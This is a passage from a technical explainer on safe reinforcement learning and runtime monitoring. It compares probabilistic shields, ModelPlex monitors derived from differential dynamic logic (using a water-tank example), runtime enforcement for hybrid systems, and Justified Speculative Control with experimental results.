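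Their example has a threshold of 0.5. A fair coin toss sends the agent into a left or a right branch. In each branch, the agent chooses once between a careful action certain to end well and a risky action certain to end badly. This gives four policies that don't randomise.

| Choice in the left branch | Choice in the right branch | Total risk | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
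| risky | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| careful | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield never interferes with a safe policy. It must then permit the risky action on the left, because the safe policy in the second row takes it, and on the right, because the safe policy in the third row does. Now suppose the agent follows the policy in the last row. If the coin sends it left, the shield receives exactly the same information as it would under the second policy, and if the coin sends it right, the same as under the third. The shield therefore permits the risky action either way, and the agent always ends badly. To prevent this, a shield must block the risky action in at least one branch, which means interfering with a safe policy.

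For other thresholds, Heck and colleagues add a random step before the example and choose its probabilities so that the total risk meets the threshold if and only if the risk in the two-branch part is at most 0.5.

A probability threshold applies to all the runs that might happen, but a shield observes only the run that does. More computing power wouldn't solve this problem. However, the proof assumes that the shield receives only the history of the run and the agent's current proposal. A shield that could also look up what the agent would have done in the other branch could tell the policies apart.

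Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get around the problem by making the agent declare part of its plan. The agent starts with a risk budget of ν. Along with each action, it assigns a budget to every state that might come next, and the shield enforces two conditions:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may receive a budget below its minimal risk.

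Before the coin toss, an agent with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to the left branch and 0 to the right, or the reverse. It can't assign 1 to both, because the average would exceed 0.5. The risky action is then available only in the branch assigned 1. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one, even when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

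A risk budget makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn how to use the budget as well as how to act. In the 2025 experiments, the shielded agent stayed within its risk limit in every environment, including a version of *Pac-Man* whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, but the delay was much longer in two grid worlds where the direct route ran past lava and the agent had to find a detour.

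### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues keep the ordinary shield, which needs no declarations from the agent, and ask how much of the two guarantees it can retain. The shield has no information about the branches that didn't occur, so it must rely on assumptions about them.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken:

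Σ pₖ · (risk(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ)) ≤ ν − V(s₀).

Here sₖ and aₖ are the state and action at step k, and pₖ is the probability that the run would reach step k in this way. The right-hand side is the extra risk the threshold leaves available at the start. Once a proposed action would push the total above this amount, the shield permits only the safest actions.

On the delivery route, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, so the robot may take it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it. This shield's memory, which the δ-shield lacks, is enough to keep the robot under the threshold here. It isn't enough in the two-branch example. The allowance there is 0.5, and the risky action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in whichever branch occurs, so the shield permits it in both.

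The pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It starts from the highest risk any policy could produce and gives the agent credit for each choice that lowers that risk. The agent may take risks only when its credit is at least as large as the gap between the highest possible risk and the threshold. On the delivery route, the gap is 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. A robot that proposes the first shortcut has no credit, so the shield blocks the shortcut. A robot that starts with the slow path gets a credit of 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, so the shield allows the second shortcut. In the two-branch example, the gap is 0.5 and an agent that proposes the risky action has no credit, so the shield blocks that action in both branches.

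Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to treating a defendant as innocent until proven guilty, and the pessimistic shield to treating a defendant as guilty until proven innocent. The optimistic shield keeps strong permissiveness but only weak safety, meaning that for any single run, some safe policy could have made the same choices. The pessimistic shield keeps strong safety but only weak permissiveness, as it may block a choice whenever some unsafe policy would have acted the same way up to that point.

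### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is stricter than it needs to be. In the two-branch example, a shield could permit the risky action on the left and always block it on the right, and the total risk would never exceed 0.5. It could also do the reverse, or permit the risky action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated, meaning that they are strongly safe but would become unsafe if they left any more policies unchanged.

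Every finite MDP provably has a saturated shield, and usually many. The theory gives no basis for preferring one over another, and no general method for computing one in full. In practice, Heck and colleagues use the agent's own behaviour to decide which safe policies the shield should allow.

The offline method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's past choices. For each choice, it calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield permitted that choice too. It adds the choice if this risk is at most ν and skips it otherwise. In the two-branch example, if the log lists the risky action on the left before the one on the right, the method adds the left action and rejects the right one, because permitting both would raise the risk to 1. The reverse order would produce the opposite shield. Every shield along the way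 is strongly safe, and with more data the sequence approaches a saturated shield.

The online method needs no log. It runs the same procedure after each episode, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on. Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield in the middle of an episode can be unsafe, though it would seem less wasteful. Suppose an episode can go left or right, and the shield adds the risky action in whichever branch the run takes. Each update would be safe by itself, but an agent that took the risky action in either branch would never be stopped.

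| Shield | Total risk always within ν? | Leaves every safe policy untouched? |
|---|---|---|
| δ-shield | no | no |
| Optimistic | no | yes |
| Pessimistic | yes | no, and often very strict |
| Saturated | yes | no, but can't permit more without losing safety |
| Offline and online | yes | no, but approach a saturated shield with more data |

### What the shields permit in practice

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit, a power manager that serves requests until its battery runs out, and two drone-delivery grids. The table gives their results at a threshold of 20% for an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety. In each pair, the first number is the probability of reaching a bad state and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permits. The classical shield permits only the safest actions, and the additive δ-shield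 compares risks by subtraction instead of multiplication.

| Model | States | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 94% | 12.5% / 97% |
| Power manager | 797 | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / about 100% | 6.2% / 87% | 9.7% / 91% |
| Small drone grid | 1,859 | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / about 100% | 16.0% / 54% | 20.0% / 66% |
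| Large drone grid | 87,000 | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% | 20.0% / 74% |

The additive δ-shield exceeded the threshold on two of the four models, where it blocked almost nothing. On the large drone grid it permitted more choices at a lower risk than the new shields, but its construction doesn't guarantee this. The original δ-shield behaved exactly like the classical one on all four models, because each had a policy with zero risk. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as both. The optimistic shield let the risk on the large drone grid rise to 58.6%, so its weak form of safety offers little protection in practice.

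The offline and online shields depend on situations recurring. When an agent acted at random on the small drone grid, the offline shield permitted 72% of choices, no more than the classical shield. A version that uses only the current state, not the history, permitted 81%, and the risk was still only 2.7%. Random behaviour rarely repeats a long history, which probably explains the difference. For the reward-seeking agent on the same grid, the version without history permitted only 24% of choices, compared with 66% when the shield used the history.

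In most cases, the offline shield neared its final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps of data. The slowest online shield handled about 700 decisions per second on a single processor core, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield on the same model. None of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory.

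## How is a monitor derived from a model of continuous motion?

A safety game needs a finite set of states, but a water level can take infinitely many values and keeps changing between control decisions. Alshiekh and colleagues used a coarse description of their tank with 602 states. ModelPlex instead keeps the real numbers and the differential equations. It starts from a proof that the model is safe and turns that model into an arithmetic condition that a processor can check in every control cycle.

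### Programs that contain differential equations

In differential dynamic logic (dL), a model is a hybrid program, a short program whose statements can include differential equations. In the table, α and β stand for hybrid programs.

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value of e |
| x := ∗ | gives x any real number |
| ?Q | continues if Q is true and discards the run if it is false |
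| α; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α∗ | repeats α any number of times, including zero |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | lets x follow the equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |

Several of these statements leave the outcome open, and Platzer gives two reasons. Nobody knows exactly what the car in front will do, so the model has to allow for every possibility. Engineers may also want to leave out details of their own controller. A real cruise control takes into account the gear, the engine speed and the passengers' comfort, but a model that just permits "accelerate or brake" is easier to reason about. If every permitted action is provably safe, the model is called a control envelope, and the proof covers any controller that takes only permitted actions.

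Mitsch and Platzer use a water tank as their running example. The level is x, the maximum level is m, and the controller sets the net flow f at least once every ε seconds. One control cycle has two parts, the controller and the "plant", which is the engineers' word for the physical process:

- ctrl: f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)
- plant: t := 0; {x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

The controller may choose any flow rate f between draining 1 litre per second and the inflow that would just fill the tank by the end of the cycle. The plant then resets a stopwatch t, and the level changes at the rate f for at most ε seconds. In a first version of the model, the controller could always choose an inflow of 1 litre per second, which would overfill a nearly full tank.

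dL has two operators for what happens when a program runs:

- [α]P means that P is true after all runs of α.
- ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after some run of α.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the control period is 1 second and the level is 9.4 litres. Then [ctrl; plant](x ≤ 10) is true, because no permitted flow can overfill the tank in one cycle. ⟨ctrl; plant⟩(x = 10) is also true, because the controller could choose an inflow of 0.6 litres per second for the full second, but ⟨ctrl; plant⟩(x = 10.2) is false.

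The standard safety theorem has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe.

If the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", then "safe" is true after any number of control cycles, whatever the controller and the environment do within the model. For the tank, "init" requires the level x to be between 0 and m and the control period to be positive, and "safe" means 0 ≤ x ≤ m.

### The proof by invariant

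A run can contain any number of cycles, so the proof can't go through them one at a time. It uses an invariant J instead and consists of three smaller proofs:

- init → J: the invariant holds at the start.
- J → [ctrl; plant] J: one cycle preserves it.
- J → safe: it implies the safety condition.

For the tank, J can be the safety condition itself, so only the second proof takes work. After t seconds the level is x + f·t. If f is zero or negative, the level hasn't risen. If f is positive, then f·t is at most f·ε, which is at most m − x, so the level is at most m. The controller doesn't have to enforce the lower limit, because the plant model includes x ≥ 0, since no real tank holds a negative amount of water.

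Often the safety condition is too weak to be its own invariant. The bouncing ball must never rise above its starting height H, but a ball that is exactly at H and moving upwards satisfies this condition and will break it a moment later. Platzer's invariant adds a link between the height x and the velocity v: 2gx = 2gH − v², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is the conservation of energy, and since v² is never negative, it implies that x is at most H. A bounce turns v into −v, which leaves v² unchanged. For the flight between bounces, the proof compares how fast the two sides of the equation change. The left side changes at the rate 2gv and the right side at the rate −2v·(−g), which is also 2gv, so the two sides stay equal. The proof doesn't require solving the differential equation, which is useful because many differential equations have no solution that arithmetic can express.

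Researchers build and check these proofs in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Platzer reports that the part of the prover users must trust has fewer than 2,000 lines of code. The prover can find many invariants itself, but people still have to help with difficult models, partly because deciding whether a formula about real numbers is true can take doubly exponential time.

### Why the monitor compares two states

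The theorem applies to the model, but in the real tank a valve may stick, and an unverified program, perhaps a learned policy, chooses the flow. Monitoring only the safety condition would again raise the alarm too late. The invariant is often stricter, so monitoring it may raise the alarm before an accident. Even that alarm would come too late, because the proof guarantees that the verified controller is safe only if it starts from a state that satisfies the invariant. Mitsch and Platzer add that an invariant describes what stays the same when the model runs, not whether the real system behaves like the model.

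The monitor compares consecutive states. A real system fits the model if it reaches only states that the model could also reach. In the water tank example, a controller that uses half the permitted inflow fits, and so does one that runs more often than once every ε seconds, but one that runs less often does not. Engineers can't prove the fit in advance because nobody has exact equations for the real tank, so the monitor checks it for the run in progress.

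Let x, f and t be the values at the previous sample, and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ the values at the present one. The condition to check is

⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺),

or "some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones". The safety theorem uses the operator for all runs because every behaviour of the model has to be safe. The monitor uses the operator for some run because a single explanation of the change is enough.

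### From the formula to arithmetic

A processor can't evaluate this formula quickly, because it contains a loop, an open choice and a differential equation. ModelPlex rewrites it with the proof rules of dL. Each step produces a formula that is equivalent to the previous one or implies it, so any state change that satisfies the last formula also satisfies the first.

1. Drop the loop. A run of one cycle is also a run of "any number of cycles", so it is enough to check one cycle. The monitor becomes slightly stricter, since it now rejects a change that the model could explain only with two cycles.
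2. Replace the controller's choice. The statement f := ∗ becomes "there is a flow f", and the test becomes the requirement −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
3. Solve the differential equation. After T seconds, the level is x + f·T. The formula now requires a duration T for which x + f·T = x⁺ and T = t⁺. At every moment s from 0 to T, it also requires x + f·s ≥ 0 and s ≤ ε.
4. Eliminate "there is". The flow has to equal f⁺ and the duration has to equal t⁺, so the prover substitutes these values.
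5. Eliminate "at every moment". The level changes along a straight line, so it is never negative if it is not negative at either end.

What remains is pure arithmetic:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x + f⁺·t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

To derive the monitor, a prover attempts to prove that every pair of states fits the model. This proof cannot be completed, because some pairs do not fit. The prover removes whatever is always true, and the remaining conditions become the monitor. When the measurements from a run satisfy these conditions, they complete the proof for that run.

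An engineer could write the formula for a tank by hand, but Mitsch and Platzer point out that it is easy to make mistakes. For example, the engineer might translate the statement t := 0 into the condition t⁺ = 0, which is wrong because the stopwatch keeps running after it is reset. The engineer might also forget that x ≥ 0 must hold at both the start and the end of the cycle.

The computationally demanding reasoning happens before the system runs. Evaluating the finished formula on actual numbers takes time proportional to its length, although rounding needs some care. Mitsch and Platzer presented the method in 2014 with a prototype that often needed manual guidance. Their 2016 version derives controller monitors fully automatically. They prove that a program can always find a monitor if the control cycle contains no further loops, the differential equations have solutions, and any disturbance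 adds at most a constant amount to the rates of change.

### The tank in numbers

With a capacity of 10, a control period of 1 and a level of 9.4, the limit on the inflow is (10 − 9.4)/1 = 0.6. The monitor therefore accepts a proposed inflow of 0.5. If the controller proposes 0.8, the level could reach 10.2 before the next cycle, so the monitor rejects the command and the tank uses a fallback action, such as draining.

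One second later, the level should be 9.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 9.9. Suppose the sensor reads 9.97. The tank hasn't overflowed, and both the safety condition and the invariant still hold, but the monitor raises an alarm because the equation x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ is false. The alarm is justified because something is adding 0.07 litres per second that the model doesn't include. At a level of 9.97, the model would permit an inflow of 0.03, which with the extra 0.07 would take the level to 10.07 over the next second.

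The monitor also checks how much time has passed. If the controller runs after 1.2 seconds instead of 1, the condition t⁺ ≤ ε fails, even if the level is exactly what the equation predicts. This check is needed because a limit of 0.6 is only safe if the next decision comes within a second.

### The two correctness theorems

The first theorem is about the whole formula, which Mitsch and Platzer call the model monitor. If the safety theorem has a proof, the first measured state satisfies init, and every pair of consecutive states so far satisfies the monitor, then the current state satisfies the safety condition.

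The proof is by induction over the samples. The model can reach the first state in zero cycles. Suppose it can reach the present state from the first. If the present and next states together satisfy the monitor, some run of the model leads from the present state to the next. Joining the two runs gives a run from the first state to the next state, and the safety theorem covers every run that starts in init. The same argument shows that the invariant still holds.

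As with the shields for LTL rules, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller chose its actions. Quantities irrelevant to both the model and the safety condition, such as the water temperature, may change freely.

The second theorem concerns a smaller formula, the controller monitor, which covers only the controller's decision. ModelPlex derives it by skipping the differential equation, which is valid because the model allows the equation to run for zero seconds. For the tank, the resulting formula consists mainly of the limits on the flow. If the present state satisfies the invariant and the proposed command satisfies the controller monitor, then the verified controller could have issued the same command, the invariant still holds after the decision, and the plant model can continue from there. The real tank then stays safe if it follows the model until the next cycle.

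The two theorems depend on each other. The controller monitor works only from a state that satisfies the invariant, and the model monitor establishes this at the start of each cycle.

### Allowing for disturbances in advance

The model monitor can report a deviation only after it has happened. If the controller had chosen an inflow of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the unexplained 0.07 would have overfilled the tank in that same cycle. The controller monitor would have accepted the command, and the model monitor would have raised its alarm only after the tank had overflowed.

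Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor. It uses a second plant model in which the level may change at any rate between f − δ and f + δ, where δ bounds the disturbance. The monitor accepts a command only if the invariant holds after every run of this plant lasting up to one control period. A third theorem guarantees that, after an accepted command, the next state and every state on the way there satisfy the invariant, provided the real disturbance stays within the bound.

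Let δ be 0.1. At a level of 9.4, the condition is 9.4 + f + 0.1 ≤ 10, so the inflow may be at most 0.5. A command of 0.55 passes the controller monitor but fails the prediction monitor. With an inflow of 0.5, the unexplained 0.07 brings the level to 9.97. The model monitor raises its alarm, but the tank cannot have overflowed. At that level, the prediction monitor accepts only flows of −0.07 or below, so the controller has to drain the tank.

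| Monitor | When it runs | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | after the controller's decision, before the command takes effect | The verified controller model allows this command in the present state. |
| Prediction monitor | at the same moment | The invariant will hold until the next cycle, even with the largest disturbance within the bound. |
| Model monitor | at the start of the next cycle, on the last two measured states | The model can explain what happened, so the safety proof still applies. |

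Mitsch and Platzer used the controller and model monitors together in a simulation of the tank with a control period of 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller chose an unsafe inflow, and the controller monitor replaced it with draining before it took effect. An extra inflow of 0.05 disturbed the tank between 12 and 14 seconds, and the model monitor detected the disturbance at 14 seconds. The controller monitor alone would have missed the disturbance, and the model monitor alone would have detected the unsafe inflow one cycle late. The tank stayed safe after the disturbance because the disturbance was small, but no prediction monitor had checked its size in this run.

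A model monitor with an exact equation would raise alarms constantly on real equipment, because no sensor reads exactly 9.9. The solution is to include the expected errors in the model before proving it safe. In a second tank model, the measured level can differ from the true one by up to u, and the real flow can exceed the commanded one by a factor of up to d. If u is 0.1, d is 1.05 and the clock is accurate, a reading of 9.4 permits an inflow of (10 − 9.4 − 0.1)/1.05, or about 0.48, instead of 0.6. The monitor then checks whether some average disturbance within these limits can explain the new reading. This monitor raises fewer false alarms, but the controller has to be more cautious and the proof is harder.

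### How large the monitors are

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for the tank and for four models that earlier work had proved safe: adaptive cruise control, a car that obeys variable speed limits, the European train control system, and a ground robot that avoids collisions. The table gives the size of each monitor as the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in its formula. The older method is the one from 2014.

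| Model | Steps in the safety proof | Model monitor, older method | Controller monitor, older method | Controller monitor, 2016 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 38 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Cruise control | 969 | 1,111 | 84 | 78 |
| Speed limit | 410 | 19,850 | 2,452 | 163 |
| Train control | 193 | not reported | 153 | not reported |
| Ground robot | 3,350 | not reported | 121 | 108 |

A monitor's size depends little on the length of the safety proof. The robot, for example, has the longest proof but one of the smaller controller monitors. The speed-limit monitors were large mostly because the older prover split the derivation into many branches and repeated similar conditions in each. The 2016 method works on a single formula, which cut the speed-limit controller monitor to a fifteenth of its earlier size. It also produces a correctness proof as it derives the monitor. The older method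 relied on outside software to simplify its results, so the prover had to check each monitor again afterwards, which took more than 226,000 proof steps for the speed-limit controller monitor.

A modern processor can easily evaluate even 20,000 operators, so the gaps in the table matter more than the sizes. For the tank, the 2016 prover also produced a model monitor, with 58 operators, but it could not yet handle the differential equations in the harder models. The equations in the robot model have no solution in arithmetic, so step 3 of the derivation doesn't work for them. The only prediction monitor in the evaluation is the tank's, with 43 operators. The evidence is therefore much better for checking a controller's decisions than for checking the physics of a complicated machine.

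### A test on self-driving software

Researchers have since used ModelPlex for cars. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies it to a car with a neural network controller. Most earlier tests on vehicles used simple simulators. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies the approach by hand to Autoware, an open-source driving system in real use. The tested component steers the car along waypoints and sets its speed.

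Autoware's control code is too complicated to prove correct directly. Ishii's model describes the waypoint's position as seen from the car, which removes the trigonometric functions, and lets the controller choose any curvature and acceleration that satisfy certain conditions. Ishii proved two theorems about the model in KeYmaera X. Under the first, which uses the operator for all runs, the car stays within a narrow band around the arc to the waypoint, and if it reaches the waypoint, its speed is within the target range. Under the second, which also uses the operator for some run, a suitable choice of accelerations will take the car to the waypoint as long as the car is moving and the waypoint is ahead.

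Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and checked the logs afterwards. Each log contained many overlapping stretches of driving, each running from a position of the car to the waypoint it was aiming for. The table gives the results with a tolerance of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, for a simple simulator and AWSIM, which models the vehicle in more detail.

| Outcome of a stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
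|---|---|---|
| Met all conditions and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the waypoint | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not satisfy the starting condition | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The second row stayed at zero for every tolerance Ishii tried. The theorems don't guarantee this, because the second theorem proves only that the car can reach the waypoint. A car could stop well short of it for good and still satisfy every condition.

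The other rows measure how much of the driving the proof covers. The proof did not cover about one stretch in six in the simple simulator and more than one in five in AWSIM. With a tolerance of 0.05 metres, the share in the first row drops to 63.9% and 43.7%. These figures leave out the tasks that produced no logs, 7 in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM. Ishii checked the logs after the drives, so the monitor never intervened, and the experiment doesn't show how often a fallback action would have interrupted the driving.

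### Between two samples

Ishii drew straight lines between the car's recorded positions to decide whether it had passed through the small circle around a waypoint. Every monitor that reads samples needs some assumption about what happens between them. The tank's sensor might read 9.4 and then 9.9 while the level briefly surged to 10.3 in between. Both readings fit the model, so the model monitor would accept them.

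More computing power can't close this gap. In *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking*, Platzer and Clarke proved that no purely numerical procedure can, in general, find all the states a continuous system can reach from a given set. This holds even for a single step and a very restricted class of functions, because a finite number of samples doesn't limit what a function does between them. They also showed that bounds on how fast the function can change are enough to make numerical approximation work.

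This is why the prediction monitor needs δ. If the level can rise by at most 0.6 litres per second, a tank that holds 9.4 litres at one sample cannot pass 10 before the next sample a second later. Without a bound, the monitors of Mitsch and Platzer still detect deviations correctly at the sampling points, but the fallback action is no longer guaranteed to keep the system safe. Engineers have to get the bound from knowledge of the equipment, such as the width of a pipe or the power of a motor, because the monitor can't derive it from the data.

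### Intervening at any moment

The monitors described so far check a command once per cycle. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can also act between cycles. Its rule is a hybrid automaton, a finite automaton in which each state has its own differential equations and a condition for staying there. The program uses the equations to calculate when the condition will fail, and issues its own command at that moment if the controller has not issued one by then.

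In Sarwar and colleagues' example, a car must stay more than 10 metres behind another. It starts 95 metres back at 10 metres per second, and the car in front drives at a constant 13.9 metres per second. A faulty controller issues one command per second and accelerates too much. Without enforcement, the gap shrinks to less than 10 metres. The rule's automaton has separate states for accelerating, cruising and slowing down. Sarwar and colleagues set its distance limits from a curve of safe speeds.

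| Time (seconds) | Controller's command | Distance (metres) | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | accelerate | 98.89 | holds the command back |
| 1.29 | none | 100.02 | carries out the delayed command |
| 5.22 | none | 99.98 | inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 | accelerate | 79.17 | suppresses the command |
| 10.67 | none | 69.99 | inserts "decelerate" |

At 15 seconds the gap is still 55.56 metres. A monitor limited to whole seconds could have made the same kinds of correction, but only earlier or with larger margins. The average response took 4.67 milliseconds per event on an ordinary laptop processor.

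Sarwar and colleagues prove that the corrected commands always satisfy the rule and that the program passes on every command that doesn't break the rule. The proof applies only if the rule is enforceable, which they define to mean that in every permitted state, some action leads to a permitted state. This definition is too weak as written, because "carry on as before" counts as an action, is always available, and leaves the state unchanged, so every rule meets the definition. The algorithm needs an action other than carrying on whenever a condition is about to fail. Whoever writes the automaton has to make sure that such an action exists, whereas the elimination in a safety game automatically finds the states without one.

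The method is also limited to classes of hybrid automata for which a computer can solve the underlying reachability problems, and Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors to future work. Between cycles, the enforcer has no new measurements and relies only on its equations. The time of 10.67 seconds is correct only if the car in front keeps its speed. If that car brakes at 10.1 seconds, the enforcer cannot observe this until 11 seconds. Its equations contain no bound on such a deviation, but the prediction monitor of Mitsch and Platzer adds one.

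## How is a verified monitor combined with a learning algorithm?

A controller monitor rules out unsafe actions but does not rank the safe ones, which a learning algorithm can do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines the two in a method called Justified Speculative Control. The method takes a model with a safety proof in dL, derives both monitors from it with ModelPlex, and puts them around any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

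### Justified Speculative Control, line by line

The algorithm's inputs include the environment, the agent's methods of choosing actions and learning from them, and the two monitors.

| Lines | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | Sets the previous and current states to the starting state, and the last action to "do nothing". |
| 4 | Repeats lines 5 to 11 until the run ends. |
| 5 | Checks with the model monitor whether the model can explain the last change of state. |
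| 6 | If it can, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor allows. |
| 7–8 | If it can't, the agent chooses among all actions. |
| 9–10 | Carries out the chosen action and reads the new state. |
| 11 | Lets the agent learn from the step. |

The printed version contains a slip. After line 3, nothing updates the last action, so line 5 would compare every later change with "do nothing" and would often reject it. The formal definition used in the proof has the action the agent really took. According to that definition, the agent may take action u in state sᵢ if

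CM(u, sᵢ) ∨ ¬MM(sᵢ₋₁, uᵢ₋₁, sᵢ),

where CM is the controller monitor and MM the model monitor. In words, either the controller monitor allows u, or the model monitor has just rejected the last step.

The free choice in line 8 is the "speculation" in the method's name. A Simplex system hands control to a trusted controller when something looks wrong, but Fulton and Platzer's method instead lifts the restrictions on the agent's actions. They argue that the restrictions came from a model that has just proved inaccurate. If the model assumes a dry road and the car is on ice, the model's list of safe actions might leave out the only one that would help.

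### The theorem and where it stops

The safety theorem has three conditions:

- The formula init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe has a proof.
- The run starts in a state that satisfies "init".
- The model describes the environment accurately. This means that whenever the controller model allows an action, the environment responds to it in a way that the plant model allows.

Every state the agent reaches while learning then satisfies "safe". The third condition covers only actions the controller model allows, so the environment may respond unexpectedly to other actions.

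If the model is accurate, the model monitor accepts every step, so the agent always chooses from the actions that the controller monitor allows. The induction behind the ModelPlex theorems then applies, so the safety theorem holds from the first step of training and for any learning algorithm. Fulton and Platzer extend it to the finished policy if the designers supply a fallback policy known to be safe.

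The theorem provides no guarantee for the unrestricted actions taken at line 8, because the agent never reaches that line in an accurately modelled environment. Such an action may itself be unsafe. The danger can also continue after the environment matches the model again, because the controller monitor is reliable only in states that satisfy the invariant. Suppose a skid leaves a car 3 metres behind another and closing at 4 m/s, when it needs 4 metres to match the other car's speed. If the next step fits the model, the model monitor accepts it and the agent returns to its list of "safe" actions, although a crash is now unavoidable.

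### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another along a straight road. The state consists of the gap between the cars and their relative velocity. The follower can brake to open the gap, accelerate to close it, or keep the gap constant if the speeds already match. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it could still avoid a collision by braking at the next decision.

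Suppose the follower decides once a second and can either reduce its closing speed by 2 m/s each second or increase it by 1 m/s. It is closing at 4 m/s. If it accelerates for a second, it uses up 4.5 metres of the gap and is then closing at 5 m/s, so it needs another 6.25 metres to match speeds. The monitor allows the acceleration if the gap is 11 metres and blocks it if the gap is 10.

The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table that estimates the future reward for every action in every state. After training, Fulton and Platzer ran the learned policy from every starting state except those from which a crash was inevitable. A run counts as "fell behind" if the follower brakes so often that it loses the leader, and as "steady" if it neither crashes nor falls behind. In a second version, a disturbance that the model didn't include moved the cars 2 units closer together with a probability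 of 5%. The results table gives the number of starting states that led to each outcome.

| Environment | Training steps | Monitored: crashed | Monitored: fell behind | Monitored: steady | Plain: crashed | Plain: fell behind | Plain: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| As modelled | 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
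| As modelled | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With errors | 1,000 | 3 | 12,539 | 306 | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
| With errors | 10,000 | 7 | 12,502 | 339 | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| With errors | 100,000 | 5 | 12,359 | 484 | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitored agent never crashed in the accurately modelled environment, as the theorem guarantees. In the version with injected errors, which the theorem doesn't cover, crashes were still rare, and Fulton and Platzer attribute all of them to those errors.

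The paper's text also states that the monitored agent fell behind in significantly fewer cases, but its table shows the opposite. After 100,000 steps in the modelled environment, the monitored agent fell behind from 12,375 starting states and the plain agent from 2,284. The monitored agent had more steady runs, but mainly because it had more crash-free runs. Of its crash-free runs, 3.7% were steady, compared with 3.1% for the plain agent. After 10,000 steps, the plain agent had the higher share, 4.0% against 2.4%.

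The monitors therefore mostly replaced crashes with cases where the car fell behind. This is consistent with the proof, because a car that always brakes is safe in the model. The experiment is also a weak test of what a good learner could achieve within the monitors' limits, because plain Q-learning learned very little. After 100,000 steps it still crashed from 82% of the starting states, hardly fewer than after 1,000.

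### Masking, replacement and projection

Justified Speculative Control removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, as a pre-shield does. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues call this masking in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They divide post-shields into replacement, which substitutes some other safe action, and projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice.

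The water tank example illustrates the difference. When the tank holds 9.4 litres, its monitor allows any flow from −1 to 0.6 litres per second. Suppose the agent's network can output any number from −1 to 1 and outputs 0.8.

| Method | Resulting flow | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.48, after rescaling | a description of all the safe actions |
| Replacement with a fallback action | −1, if the fallback is to drain | one safe action |
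| Replacement at random | anything from −1 to 0.6 | a way to sample safe actions |
| Projection | 0.6 | the solution to an optimisation problem at every step |

Masking is simple when the agent has a short list of actions, because the program can cross out the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the agent's whole range to fit inside the safe range. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre, so the tank could use only flows from −0.6 to 0.6. An output of 0.8 becomes 0.48, and an output of 0.5, which was already safe, becomes 0.3. The tank can also no longer drain at full speed.

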